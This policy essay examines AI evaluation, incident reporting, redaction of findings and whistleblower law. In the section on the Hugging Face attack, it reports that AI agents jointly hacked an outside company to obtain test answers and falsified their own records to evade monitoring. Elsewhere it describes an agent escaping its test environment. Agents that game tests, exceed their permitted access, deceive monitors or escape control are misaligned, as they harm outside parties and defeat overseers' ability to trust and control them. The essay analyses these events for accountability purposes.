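The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, has not become law. Its full name includes the words "Independent Evaluation, and Reporting". In *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) describe licensed verification organisations that would evaluate whether developers' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. They support the bill but say little in the article about who would receive the findings. If a licensed verifier could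 report only to the developer, it would add expertise but little accountability.

| Law or bill | Who reports, and to whom | Trigger | Deadline | Outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act and Code of Practice** | Developer to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days under the Code | No duty; the scientific panel can send alerts |
| **California SB 53** | Developer to the Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours to another authority if life is at risk | No duty; may report as a member of the public |
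| **California AB 1405** | Auditor to the company under audit | Completed compliance audit | None stated | Must report to the company, not to the state |
| **California SB 813** | Verification organisation to a state agency and the legislature | Designation by the state | Yearly | Reports on itself, not on developers |
| **New York RAISE Act** | Developer to the new state office | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | IRMI mentions no duty |
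| **Illinois SB 315: incidents** | Developer to the emergency agency and attorney general | Reasonable belief that a critical safety incident occurred | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at risk | No duty mentioned by Crowell & Moring; may report as a member of the public |
| **Illinois SB 315: audits** | Auditor to the developer, which gives the state a copy on request | Yearly audit from 2028 | Public summary within 30 days of receipt | No direct report to the state mentioned by Crowell & Moring |
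| **FRONTIER Act (bill)** | Not specified by Freedman and Hadfield | Evaluation by a licensed verifier | Not specified by Freedman and Hadfield | Would evaluate safety frameworks |

None of the enacted laws appears to contain anything like the last step of section 10A, in which the auditor reports to the regulator because the company has not.

### Why the Hugging Face attack reportedly didn't count

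About 700 agents broke into another company's systems, and California apparently had no right to a report. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on 10 August 2026 that the incident "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Goyal and colleagues also write that the incident triggered no mandatory report, but they cite the same article, so they don't independently confirm it.

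SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident.

| Kind of incident | Does the Hugging Face attack fit? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changing or stealing them, with death or bodily injury as a result | No, because there were no reported injuries |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Probably not |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury | No, for lack of any reported injury |
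| A model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in certain circumstances | Arguably |

The second kind depends on the definition of catastrophic risk, which requires the model to do one of the things on a short list. The list includes carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evading the developer's control, and the agents did both. But the definition also requires a risk that a single incident will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Nobody has reported damage on anything like that scale.

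The fourth kind is the most likely to apply, because it doesn't require an injury. The agents falsified parts of their own records, which looks like deception aimed at OpenAI's monitoring. The law excludes behaviour in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Mission Local and Goyal and colleagues both paraphrase the law as covering behaviour outside an evaluation, which makes the exclusion sound broader than it is. The agents were taking a test of hacking skill, which isn't designed to make a model deceive its developer, so the exclusion, read literally, probably doesn't apply.

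OpenAI's best argument rests on the last condition, which requires the deception to happen "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI could say that cheating on a test doesn't make the deaths of 50 people any more likely. A critic could answer that agents that jointly attack an outside company to get test answers might attack a hospital for another reason. SB 53 doesn't define how much evidence "demonstrates" requires, and the developer is the first to judge whether to file a report.

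Snow spoke 16 days before METR and Redwood published their findings, and before the investigators knew that the agents' attempts at falsification had succeeded. State officials therefore probably ruled the incident out without the best evidence for the fourth category. Snow seems to have been right about the other three categories.

Lawmakers chose this narrow trigger. A California State Assembly analysis lists, among the changes to SB 53, limiting some categories of incident to those that cause harm. Lawmakers also weakened a provision on reporting hacking incidents, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is a reasonable aim, since a stolen laptop at OpenAI shouldn't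 require a report to the state. But the law seems to have missed the kind of event its drafters most wanted to hear about. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. OpenAI has since called for SB 53 to be strengthened.

Shorter deadlines in other states won't solve this. Illinois closely follows the definitions in SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A developer that decides an event isn't a critical safety incident has no report to make, whether the deadline is 15 days or 72 hours. The EU Code looks more promising because it lists serious cybersecurity breaches, and some of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had already released. But OpenAI could still argue that the attack did not cause the serious harm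 that the EU AI Act's definition requires.

A better trigger would include near misses. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report harms that didn't materialise as well as those that did, along with evidence of dangerous abilities such as deception. The Friday restart would qualify because an agent got out, even though it did no damage. Regulators would receive many more reports, most of them probably about trivial events. A short form for minor cases would keep the burden tolerable.

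### The argument over public release

A report to a regulator can stay secret, so reporting a finding there doesn't settle whether the public should hear about it. Freedman and Hadfield argue that the public now learns only what the companies choose to disclose. They write that no independent institution would have discovered the summer's incidents if the developers had kept quiet. That claim is a bit too strong for the Hugging Face attack, because Hugging Face's own security team had noticed suspicious activity. It fits Anthropic's incidents much better, because Anthropic's models had broken into three outside companies months earlier and nobody had detected the break-ins at the time.

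OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records, where it discovered that a contractor had accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. This is the best evidence that publication helps developers learn from one another. It doesn't quite prove that the public had to be told, since a confidential warning from OpenAI to its competitors might have prompted the same search. Kolt and colleagues propose such a system, in which developers share information on risks and safeguards, and only contributors receive any. Several of these researchers worked at Google DeepMind, which would participate.

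Sharing findings only among developers wouldn't help a hospital choosing between two companies' agents, or a voter who wants to know whether the law works. It would also let developers alone decide how seriously to take one another's failures. Public findings let journalists, customers and legislators apply pressure. That may have happened here, since California's hearing took place after OpenAI had disclosed the attack.

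The case against publication begins with the two worries that already shape evaluators' contracts, misuse of the details and loss of trade secrets.

Publication can also make staff less candid. An engineer who expects to read her incident memo in a newspaper may write a vaguer one, or make a phone call instead. Aviation partly addresses this through a confidential scheme, run by NASA since 1976, in which pilots and other aviation staff report their own mistakes. NASA removes the names and publishes the lessons, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't use the reports to punish people, although accidents and crimes fall outside the scheme. A company can therefore publish what went wrong without naming the engineer. It is harder to justify withholding the company's name, because customers need it to act on the information.

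Raw incident counts can mislead too. A developer that checks its logs carefully will find more incidents than one that hardly looks, so it may appear more dangerous. Brundage and colleagues argue that public transparency alone can't create justified trust, partly because interpreting many of the details requires expert judgement.

These reasons justify leaving details out of a public report, but not keeping the whole finding secret. A reader can learn that an agent escaped for an hour, that a manager kept quiet and that the developer has since changed its rules without learning how the agent got out. Serious findings should therefore be public by default, with a delay if the weakness still exists. Security researchers already work this way, and commonly give a software company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it.

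State governments plan to publish much less. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report that anonymises and combines information about the incidents it has reviewed. Illinois will publish a similar report, without anything that would compromise trade secrets or security, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Because there are so few frontier developers, anonymised incidents may be easy to trace to a company or too vague to be useful. If the reporting threshold stays where it is, there may be no incidents to include.

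### A full version and a public version

Brundage and colleagues recommend that boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators receive the full report, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. Several laws and bills use a similar split. According to LegiPlex, SB 1047 would have required developers to keep an unredacted copy of each yearly audit and show it to the attorney general on request. SB 53 lets developers redact the documents it requires them to publish, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can and keep the original for five years. Signatories of the EU Code send full risk documentation to the AI Office and, where necessary, publish summaries.

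The Friday restart shows how the split could work.

| | Full version | Public version |
|---|---|---|
| **Event** | Run, times, log entries and how the agent got out | An agent left its test environment for about an hour after a restart without the required approval |
| **People** | Names and interview notes | An engineer and a manager, without names |
| **Company's response** | Messages showing who knew and when | A manager knew within three days and did not report it |
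| **Conclusion** | The developer broke its published restart rule | The same sentence |
| **Omissions** | None | Names, and technical details that could help someone repeat the escape |

The conclusion should be worded identically in both versions. A public version that said only that "the evaluators identified opportunities to strengthen restart procedures" might be true and still mislead readers. It would also help if the evaluator wrote both versions, since she knows which details support the conclusion.

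Accounts of the Illinois law differ on what developers must publish. Crowell & Moring describe a "high-level summary" of the audit report, published within 30 days of the developer receiving it. Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* says that developers will publish redacted audit reports. This matters because a developer could leave an awkward finding out of a summary without readers noticing, whereas redactions would be visible. Crowell & Moring are probably more reliable on the wording, since they quote the phrase.

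Officials who have the full report can check whether the public summary is fair. In Illinois they will have to request the report first, and they will have little reason to do so if the summary is mild. The developer must already keep the report for the life of the model plus five years, so sending the state a copy automatically would take almost no extra work.

The regulator also has to be able to use what it receives. Kolt and colleagues want government recipients to have strong information security, technical competence, the power to respond, and independence. California and Illinois have chosen emergency agencies as recipients, and New York its financial regulator. None is an obvious expert on AI agents, although New York's office belongs to a department that is used to supervising companies and keeping their secrets. Kolt and colleagues suggest sending different information to different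 bodies, so that a finding about hacking goes to a cybersecurity agency. If no official can understand the full version of a finding, the developer risks a leak for very little benefit.

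## How can a developer be prevented from suppressing or editing findings?

Rules about who must receive a finding do not help if the developer can block it first. A developer can usually do this without banning the report, by taking another month to review the text or by leaving an awkward subject out of the next agreement.

The table lists seven ways to lose a finding and gives a rule from AI or another field that deals with each problem.

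| How a finding gets lost | Example from AI evaluation | A rule that exists somewhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Refusal of approval** | Evaluators in Anthropic's lowest tier need its permission to publish | Medical journal editors tell authors to avoid contracts that interfere with independent publication |
| **Broad redaction** | OpenAI could cut almost anything non-public from the Hugging Face report | US companies may cut terms from contracts they file with the SEC only if the terms are immaterial and the company treats them as private |
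| **Delay** | The public summary of OpenAI's monitoring pilot came out ten weeks after the work ended | US law generally gives sponsors of many clinical trials a year to post their results |
| **Narrowed scope** | OpenAI limited the Hugging Face team to seven questions | An auditor must normally decline a job if management's limits would force her to disclaim an opinion |
| **Withdrawal of access** | OpenAI could have declined to invite the Hugging Face team back | Owners of US nuclear plants must give resident inspectors immediate access |
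| **Ended contract** | Companies could leave METR's four-developer pilot without any public mention | US public companies must announce an auditor's departure and any serious disagreements |
| **Self-censorship** | METR left some unflattering claims out of its Frontier Risk Report | EU law forbids companies to dismiss an auditor over a difference of opinion about accounting or audit procedures |

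Self-censorship is the hardest form of suppression to prevent because evaluators do it themselves. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation group Humane Intelligence, said in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Nobody could enforce a ban on self-censorship, but the EU rule gives auditors less reason to do it by making them less likely to lose a client over a disagreement.

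### Pressure on financial auditors

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Section 303 forbids a company's officers and directors, or anyone acting under their direction, to "fraudulently influence, coerce, manipulate, or mislead" its auditor in order to make the accounts materially misleading.

The SEC's Rule 13b2-2 implements this and goes a bit further. An executive who pressures an auditor breaks the rule if he knew, or should have known, that the pressure could make the accounts misleading if it worked. The SEC doesn't have to show that he intended that result or that the pressure succeeded. The rule covers pressure to issue an unjustified report, skip necessary procedures, leave a faulty report in place or keep something from the board's audit committee.

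When the SEC adopted the rule in 2003, it gave examples of conduct that could break it. An executive might offer an auditor a future job, or respond to the auditor's objection to the accounting by threatening to cancel the audit or trying to have her taken off the team.

Suppose a vice-president at an AI developer tells an embedded evaluator that the company will look for another evaluator unless she removes the word "unsupported" from her report. A similar threat to a financial auditor could lead to an SEC case, but no comparable rule protects the evaluator. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can also, in many cases, approve each member of the evaluation team, which could make it easier to keep out someone who asked difficult questions during an earlier evaluation.

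Rule 13b2-2 allows ordinary argument. A finance director can object that an auditor has misread a contract, and a developer could likewise comment on an evaluator's draft without coercing anyone.

The rule in section 303 protects financial statements, but it would be fairly easy to adapt to AI because California's SB 53 already forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Legislators could add a ban on coercing an evaluator in ways that could make such a statement misleading. They would also need an agency willing to enforce the ban, because only the SEC, not a pressured auditor, can bring civil cases under section 303.

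### When an auditor leaves

A company could avoid all this by replacing a difficult auditor. US law allows the replacement, but Item 4.01 of the SEC's Form 8-K requires a public company to announce within four business days that its auditor has resigned, declined to continue or been dismissed.

The company must disclose whether either of the auditor's last two annual reports contained a qualified opinion, an adverse opinion or a disclaimer. It must also describe any disagreement from that period about accounting, disclosure or the scope of the audit, settled or not, that the auditor would have mentioned in her report if it had stayed unsettled.

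The company then has to show the auditor what it filed, ask her for a letter stating whether she agrees, and publish that letter too. If the company says there were no disagreements and the auditor says there were some, investors can read both accounts.

A company doesn't have to give its reason for changing auditors, so the announcement may be bland even when the auditor leaves after months of vague friction. AI evaluation lacks even this limited disclosure requirement. If METR's team left Anthropic next month, no general rule would require either side to explain what they had been arguing about.

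SEC rules also require auditors to keep the relevant records of an audit for seven years, including material on significant matters that is inconsistent with their final conclusions. An auditor who softens a conclusion therefore can't throw away the evidence for the harsher one. Knowingly and wilfully breaking the retention rules is punishable by up to ten years in prison.

Embedded evaluators may find it hard to meet a similar duty, because their working papers are often on the developer's equipment. Keeping them there is good for security, but an evaluator could lose access to her notes when her contract ends.

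### Staff who certify their employer's aircraft

Sarbanes-Oxley protects outsiders, but internal evaluators are more like the engineers at aircraft manufacturers who approve parts of their employer's designs on behalf of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, a U.S. House committee investigating the crashes published results from a 2016 survey of Boeing's certification staff. Of those who answered, 39% perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

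Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. Supervisors at manufacturers of large passenger and cargo aircraft now face civil penalties if they interfere with certification staff. The act defines interference in two ways:

- Blatant or egregious behaviour, such as harassment or threats, that a reasonable person would think was intended to influence the employee's certification work improperly.
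- Other duties that conflict with that work.

The second part of the definition would be very useful at an AI developer. A manager can weaken a risk review without openly pressuring the internal evaluator, by assigning her to help with a product launch in the same week so that she has time to check only half the evidence.

The reporting procedure is weaker. Certification staff must report interference to an office inside their own company, which investigates and passes the reports to the FAA. In 2024, an expert panel convened under the same act concluded that Boeing's reorganisation of its certification unit had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation, but thought managers could still retaliate, particularly through pay and furlough decisions. The act punishes open threats, but retaliation through a smaller pay rise is much harder to connect to a safety finding.

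### Drug companies and clinical trials

Medicine has the best evidence on what happens when a company can block publication of research on its own product. In the late 1980s a drug company commissioned Betty Dong, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, to compare its thyroid drug Synthroid with three competing products. She found all four equivalent. Her contract required the company's written consent for publication, and in January 1995 she withdrew her paper from *JAMA* shortly before publication. The journal published it in 1997.

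*Constraints on Publication Rights in Industry-Initiated Clinical Trials* (Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2006) investigated how common such terms were. The researchers compared the protocols (detailed plans) of 44 trials that Danish ethics committees approved in 1994 and 1995 with the resulting papers. Forty protocols constrained publication. In 22, the sponsor owned the data, had to approve the manuscript, or both. None of the papers mentioned any of these constraints. The researchers found similar constraints in 44 protocols from 2004.

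Ten years later, a larger study by Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (2016), examined 647 protocols for trials with industry involvement that ethics committees in three countries had approved between 2000 and 2003. Of these, 456 mentioned an agreement on publication. In 393 of those, the company could at least review manuscripts, and in some it could reject them.

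Readers still learned very little about the terms. Of 268 published trials whose agreements the researchers could see, 197 didn't report the agreement. In another comparison, 25 papers suggested their authors were free to publish, but 18 of the matching protocols contained restrictions.

Companies may have a right to block publication without using it. *Collaboration between Academics and Industry in Clinical Trials* (Rasmussen, Bero and colleagues, 2018) surveyed lead academic authors from 200 industry-funded trials in leading journals. Of the 80 who replied, nine reported disagreements with the company and three said it had delayed publication, while most thought the collaboration was beneficial. The survey probably understates the problem because it covered only trials that had reached a leading journal. A similar survey in 1996 would have missed Dong's paper, which was still unpublished.

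Turner, Matthews and colleagues avoided this problem in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (2008) by starting from the files of the Food and Drug Administration, the US drug regulator, which covered 74 trials. The regulator considered 38 of them positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. Of the other 36, three appeared as negative or questionable, 11 appeared in a way that made them look positive, and 22 were never published. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, when the real figure was 51%.

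The study couldn't establish whether the companies, the authors or the journals were responsible. It was possible only because the regulator had kept its own record of every trial.

US law has since required sponsors to post the results of many trials in a public database, generally within a year of completion. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials that were due to report. Sponsors had met the deadline for 1,722 (41%) and had posted results, on time or late, for 2,686 (64%). The government could impose fines but hadn't done so, which probably explains much of the shortfall.

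AI evaluators already do better than those trial authors at disclosing the terms they work under. METR's main reports describe its terms, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to describe its terms at OpenAI as an essential part of their agreement.

### How METR judges a redaction

A redaction statement doesn't tell readers whether a cut was justified. To judge that, METR has used four criteria in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports:

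1. **Scope:** what kind of information did the company cut, and how much?
2. **Justification:** does METR agree with the reasons the company gave publicly?
3. **Balance:** do the cuts strike a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and the public's interest in transparency?
4. **Materiality:** do any of the cuts bear on METR's substantive disagreements with the report?

The table shows how METR applied these criteria in its first review, from October 2025, and in its March 2026 *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, which covers Claude Opus 4.6.

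| Criterion | October 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | Fairly small cuts about training, data filtering, differences between models and internal research | Five passages |
| **Justification** | METR accepted both reasons, misuse risk and commercial sensitivity | METR mostly agreed, but found that one passage labelled as intellectual property was only commercially sensitive |
| **Balance** | Reasonable | Reasonable, though Anthropic could publish part of one passage at little cost |
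| **Materiality** | Estimates of computing growth and details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4 were material | The cuts had no large influence on METR's conclusions |

The results for October 2025 show that a cut can be both material and justified. METR needed the computing estimate to judge how capable Opus 4 was, but agreed that Anthropic should keep it private. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic changed its public report to mention that it had shared the estimate, so readers knew that part of METR's conclusion depended on a number they couldn't see.

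This conflict will recur, because Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives computing and training as examples of commercially sensitive information.

The criteria were of limited use in these reviews because METR mostly applied them to cuts in Anthropic's text rather than its own. In March 2026 Anthropic could still veto METR's entire review, including its verdict on Anthropic's redactions. METR disclosed the veto and wrote that it wanted future publication reviews to cover only redactions. Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's work seven months later.

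METR also reworded one minor criticism in that review to reveal less about how training had changed between two models. It disclosed the rewording and said that none of its major conclusions depended on the missing information.

METR's best protection against hidden softening of its findings was to prepare both its original review and the updated one for publication, with a list of every criticism it had dropped after Anthropic revised the risk report. The list contains two significant issues, six minor ones and one that had already been resolved in private correspondence. Readers can therefore check whether Anthropic fixed a problem or METR just stopped mentioning it. For its October 2025 review, METR gave only the totals for significant issues, which had fallen from six in an earlier version to three.

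### Six draft clauses

The following clauses are an original, illustrative draft based on the precedents named beside them. No developer or evaluator has adopted them as a set, and a lawyer would need to tighten the wording.

1. **Closed redaction list.** "The developer may require a cut only to protect customer or personal data, legally privileged advice, technical trade secrets, or details that would help someone cause serious harm. It must name the ground and cut no more than that ground requires. It may not cut a conclusion." The main precedent is Anthropic's agreement with METR, which limits cuts to a few categories. The SEC's rule on contracts is stricter in one way, since it doesn't let companies cut material terms at all.

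2. **Deadline.** "The developer has ten business days from receiving a draft to request cuts. The evaluator may then publish everything the developer has not challenged. The developer may delay technical details of an unrepaired security weakness for up to 90 days." METR gave companies a week's notice of its Frontier Risk Report. The 90 days come from security research, and OpenAI's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy* has the same figure. But OpenAI only aims to authorise disclosure within that time, and researchers must wait for its permission, whereas this clause would let the evaluator publish when the time runs out.

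3. **Right to disclose and dispute.** "The evaluator may mark every cut where it falls, state the developer's ground, and say whether she agrees and whether the cut affects her conclusions." This combines METR's four criteria with the rights that METR has at Anthropic and Apollo Research has at OpenAI.

4. **Neutral arbiter.** "Before work starts, both sides name an arbiter with no financial interest in either. If they disagree about a cut, the arbiter reads the passage in private and decides within ten business days. The developer must show that the cut is justified." The precedent is the US Freedom of Information Act, under which a judge can privately read a document that an agency is withholding. The agency has to prove that one of nine exemptions applies, and must release any part it can reasonably separate from the secret. OpenAI's protocol for embedded assessments also has a part on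 dispute resolution, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

5. **Sealed full copy.** "The evaluator deposits the full report, every draft the developer saw and her working papers with an independent custodian for seven years. The arbiter, the board's safety committee and any authority with legal power to demand them may open them." Auditors' working papers are the precedent for the seven years, and the drug regulator's files for keeping a copy outside the company. The custodian could hold an encrypted copy and a third party the key, so that one break-in wouldn't expose everything.

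6. **Notice of termination.** "If either side ends the work early or declines a planned renewal, both must publish a notice within four business days. It must state who ended the work and describe any unresolved disagreement about scope, access or conclusions. Clauses 1 to 5 continue to apply." This follows Item 4.01 of Form 8-K, including the auditor's chance to give her own account.

### One disputed sentence

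Suppose the evaluator investigating the Friday restart includes this finding about the restarted training run in her draft: "The run used about six times as much computing as any earlier run, so safety tests on earlier models are weak evidence about this one."

On the eighth business day, the developer asks her to cut the whole sentence as a trade secret. Without the clauses, the request could easily succeed, because computing figures are valuable to competitors and a developer with a general right to redact confidential information wouldn't have to justify the cut further.

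Under the closed list, the developer can remove "six times", which the evaluator accepts is a technical trade secret. It can't remove the statement that earlier tests are weak evidence, because that is a conclusion. The developer and the evaluator still disagree about whether she may write that the run used "much more computing than any earlier run". The developer argues that competitors could use this to guess when its next model will appear, and she replies that readers can't assess her conclusion without knowing the reason for it.

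When the ten days for requesting cuts end, she publishes the rest of the report. The passage now reads: "Safety tests on earlier models are weak evidence about this run. The developer removed our reason as a trade secret. We consider the reason material and dispute part of the cut." A journalist can already ask the developer about the cut.

The arbiter decides ten business days later. He keeps the figure out but restores the comparison, because the developer had already described the run in public as its largest ever. The final version reads: "The run used much more computing than any earlier run, so safety tests on earlier models are weak evidence about this one."

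Readers lose one number, but the sealed copy still contains it, so an official with the power to open that copy can check whether "much more" was a fair description. If the developer had ended the contract during the dispute, it would have had to announce both the termination and the disagreement, and the arbiter would still have made a decision.

If the arbiter had ruled for the developer, the public would have the conclusion without the reason, as with Apollo Research's reports if OpenAI cuts the supporting evidence. But the evaluator could at least tell readers that an independent person had seen the passage and agreed that it was secret.

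### What the clauses would not stop

A developer could still leave a subject out of the agreement. All six clauses apply only to what an evaluator writes within the agreed scope.

The clauses also can't help with evidence the evaluator never sees. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits even to METR.

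A developer can also weaken a finding by softening its wording. If the developer suggests "limited evidence" in place of "unsupported" and the evaluator agrees, there is no cut to dispute. The deposited drafts would show the change, but only to someone with a reason to open them. Publishing a list of dropped criticisms, as METR did in March, would probably work better, though an evaluator would find it awkward to list the wording she agreed to soften.

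Self-censorship would also persist. The notice clause makes it a bit embarrassing to drop a critical evaluator, but a developer that signs only short pilots can let each one expire without ever refusing a renewal. An evaluator who wants another pilot will know this when she writes up her findings.

The arbiter might not be neutral either. Few people understand frontier training well enough to judge whether a detail is a real trade secret, and many of them work for a developer, have worked for one, or want to.

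Finally, somebody has to enforce the contract. A developer that ignores the arbiter may expect that a nonprofit won't sue a company with far more money and lawyers. A contract between the developer and the nonprofit also can't impose fines on a manager who threatens the evaluator. Congress had to pass statutes to protect auditors and aircraft certification staff with such fines.

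## What protects evaluators and the employees who talk to them?

A contract can protect an evaluator's report, but it does little for the employee who told her which file to open. If the developer dismisses him for it, he has to rely on whistleblower law. Legislators wrote nearly all of that law for people who take concerns to a government or to their own managers, and an evaluator from a private nonprofit is neither.

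### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The most detailed account is The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, had reported that OpenAI's new model Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began investigating the leak, and its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones.

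Balesni said the investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, of being the leaker. They found on the phones that some of the researchers had set their chats with him on the messaging app Signal to delete automatically. A week later, OpenAI called all three researchers into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak to The Information.

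The three describe different reasons for their firing. Korbak said OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said he heard that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He had sent Greenblatt a proposal for keeping models' reasoning visible, but he said he had removed company secrets from it and had OpenAI's permission to discuss it.

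Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She said she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. Her case may therefore have little to do with evaluators. All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI.

OpenAI said the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company also said they had broken its policies more than once and the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It told The Wall Street Journal that Signal was not an approved channel but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.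 It also mentioned, but did not describe, a "significant breach of trust" beyond anything in the researchers' public letter.

OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled or who received it. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives sent a letter on 29 October asking for both facts by 13 November. The timing is consistent with both sides' accounts. All three researchers had been arguing publicly for slower or more transparent development, which could have given OpenAI a motive to remove them. But Balesni and Korbak had also been talking to an outsider while campaigning about the kind of design that leaked, so an honest leak investigation would probably have started with people like them.

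Other employees may become more cautious, whichever side is right. CNBC (2026) reported Balesni as saying that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their phones for messages to outsiders. This account is second-hand and comes from a party to the dispute, but the fear would be reasonable, because staff can't easily avoid breaking a rule that nobody has described to them. In their letter, the three researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety groups. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi called clear and good rules on this "a key early test". OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo Research includes some strict rules, under which Apollo's researchers may speak only to approved staff unless OpenAI is involved.

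The House letter also gives an example of what an evaluator would want to hear from employees. Citing The New York Times, it says that months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. METR's agreed questions about the attack did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, so an employee who wanted METR to know about this warning would have had to raise it outside the agreed scope.

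### Why developers enforce confidentiality

OpenAI did have a leak to investigate, and the leak could have helped competitors. US trade-secret law protects information only if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret, so a company that ignores leaks may find it harder to sue over later ones. Even Anthropic, which has given METR much broader access, tells employees not to share model architectures with METR because of the high risk of leaks.

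Disappearing messages make these disputes harder to settle. Korbak called them a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley, and they limit the damage if someone steals a phone. But once the messages are deleted, OpenAI can't check them to confirm that nothing leaked, and the researchers can't use them to clear themselves. A developer and an evaluator could avoid this by agreeing on a channel that keeps records and having an outside custodian hold the records so that managers can't browse them.

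Embedded evaluation also depends on confidentiality, because no developer would let evaluators read its training code if they could share it freely. Whistleblower laws leave confidentiality in place except when certain people disclose certain information to certain recipients.

### The "Right to Warn" letter and the policies that followed

A non-disclosure agreement forbids someone to reveal specified information, while a non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism, even if it reveals no secrets. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity in 2024 when he refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement on leaving OpenAI. OpenAI backed down after the press covered the story.

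That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", complaining that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because they protect people who report lawbreaking, and many of the risks the signatories feared were not yet illegal.

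The letter asked companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements to prevent criticism of risks and to support a culture of open criticism. It also asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with "an appropriate independent organization with relevant expertise", and for companies not to retaliate against staff who went public if those routes failed. An organisation like METR would fit the quoted description well, but US whistleblower law still doesn't clearly protect employees who confide in such an organisation.

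Developers have since put some of this into their own policies. OpenAI runs a hotline that employees can use anonymously, and in October 2024 it published a Raising Concerns Policy that prohibits retaliation. The same month, Anthropic promised in its revised Responsible Scaling Policy not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage staff from publicly raising safety concerns. The EU's Code of Practice encourages signatories to tell workers every year about their whistleblower policy.

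These policies are worth having, but the employer decides how they apply in a particular case. OpenAI says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, but three former employees believe it has. Anthropic's instruction to staff to share information with METR is probably more useful to an employee when an evaluator asks them a question, because it authorises the conversation in advance and names subjects to avoid.

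### Who may tell what to whom

The table covers five laws and one bill.

| Law or bill | Whom it covers | What they may disclose | To whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California SB 53** | A frontier developer's employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act's AI safety rules | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and covered colleagues with power to investigate | Lawsuit, court orders, legal fees |
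| **AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill)** | Current and former employees and independent contractors | A violation of federal law involving AI, a poor response to a substantial and specific danger, or a security lapse that could allow theft of advanced AI | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers, and people at the employer with power to act | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages, legal fees |
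| **EU Whistleblower Directive** | Workers, contractors, contractors' staff and others who learn of a breach through work | Breaches of EU laws it covers, including the AI Act | Internal channels and authorities; the public under certain conditions | Compensation, interim relief, protection from liability |
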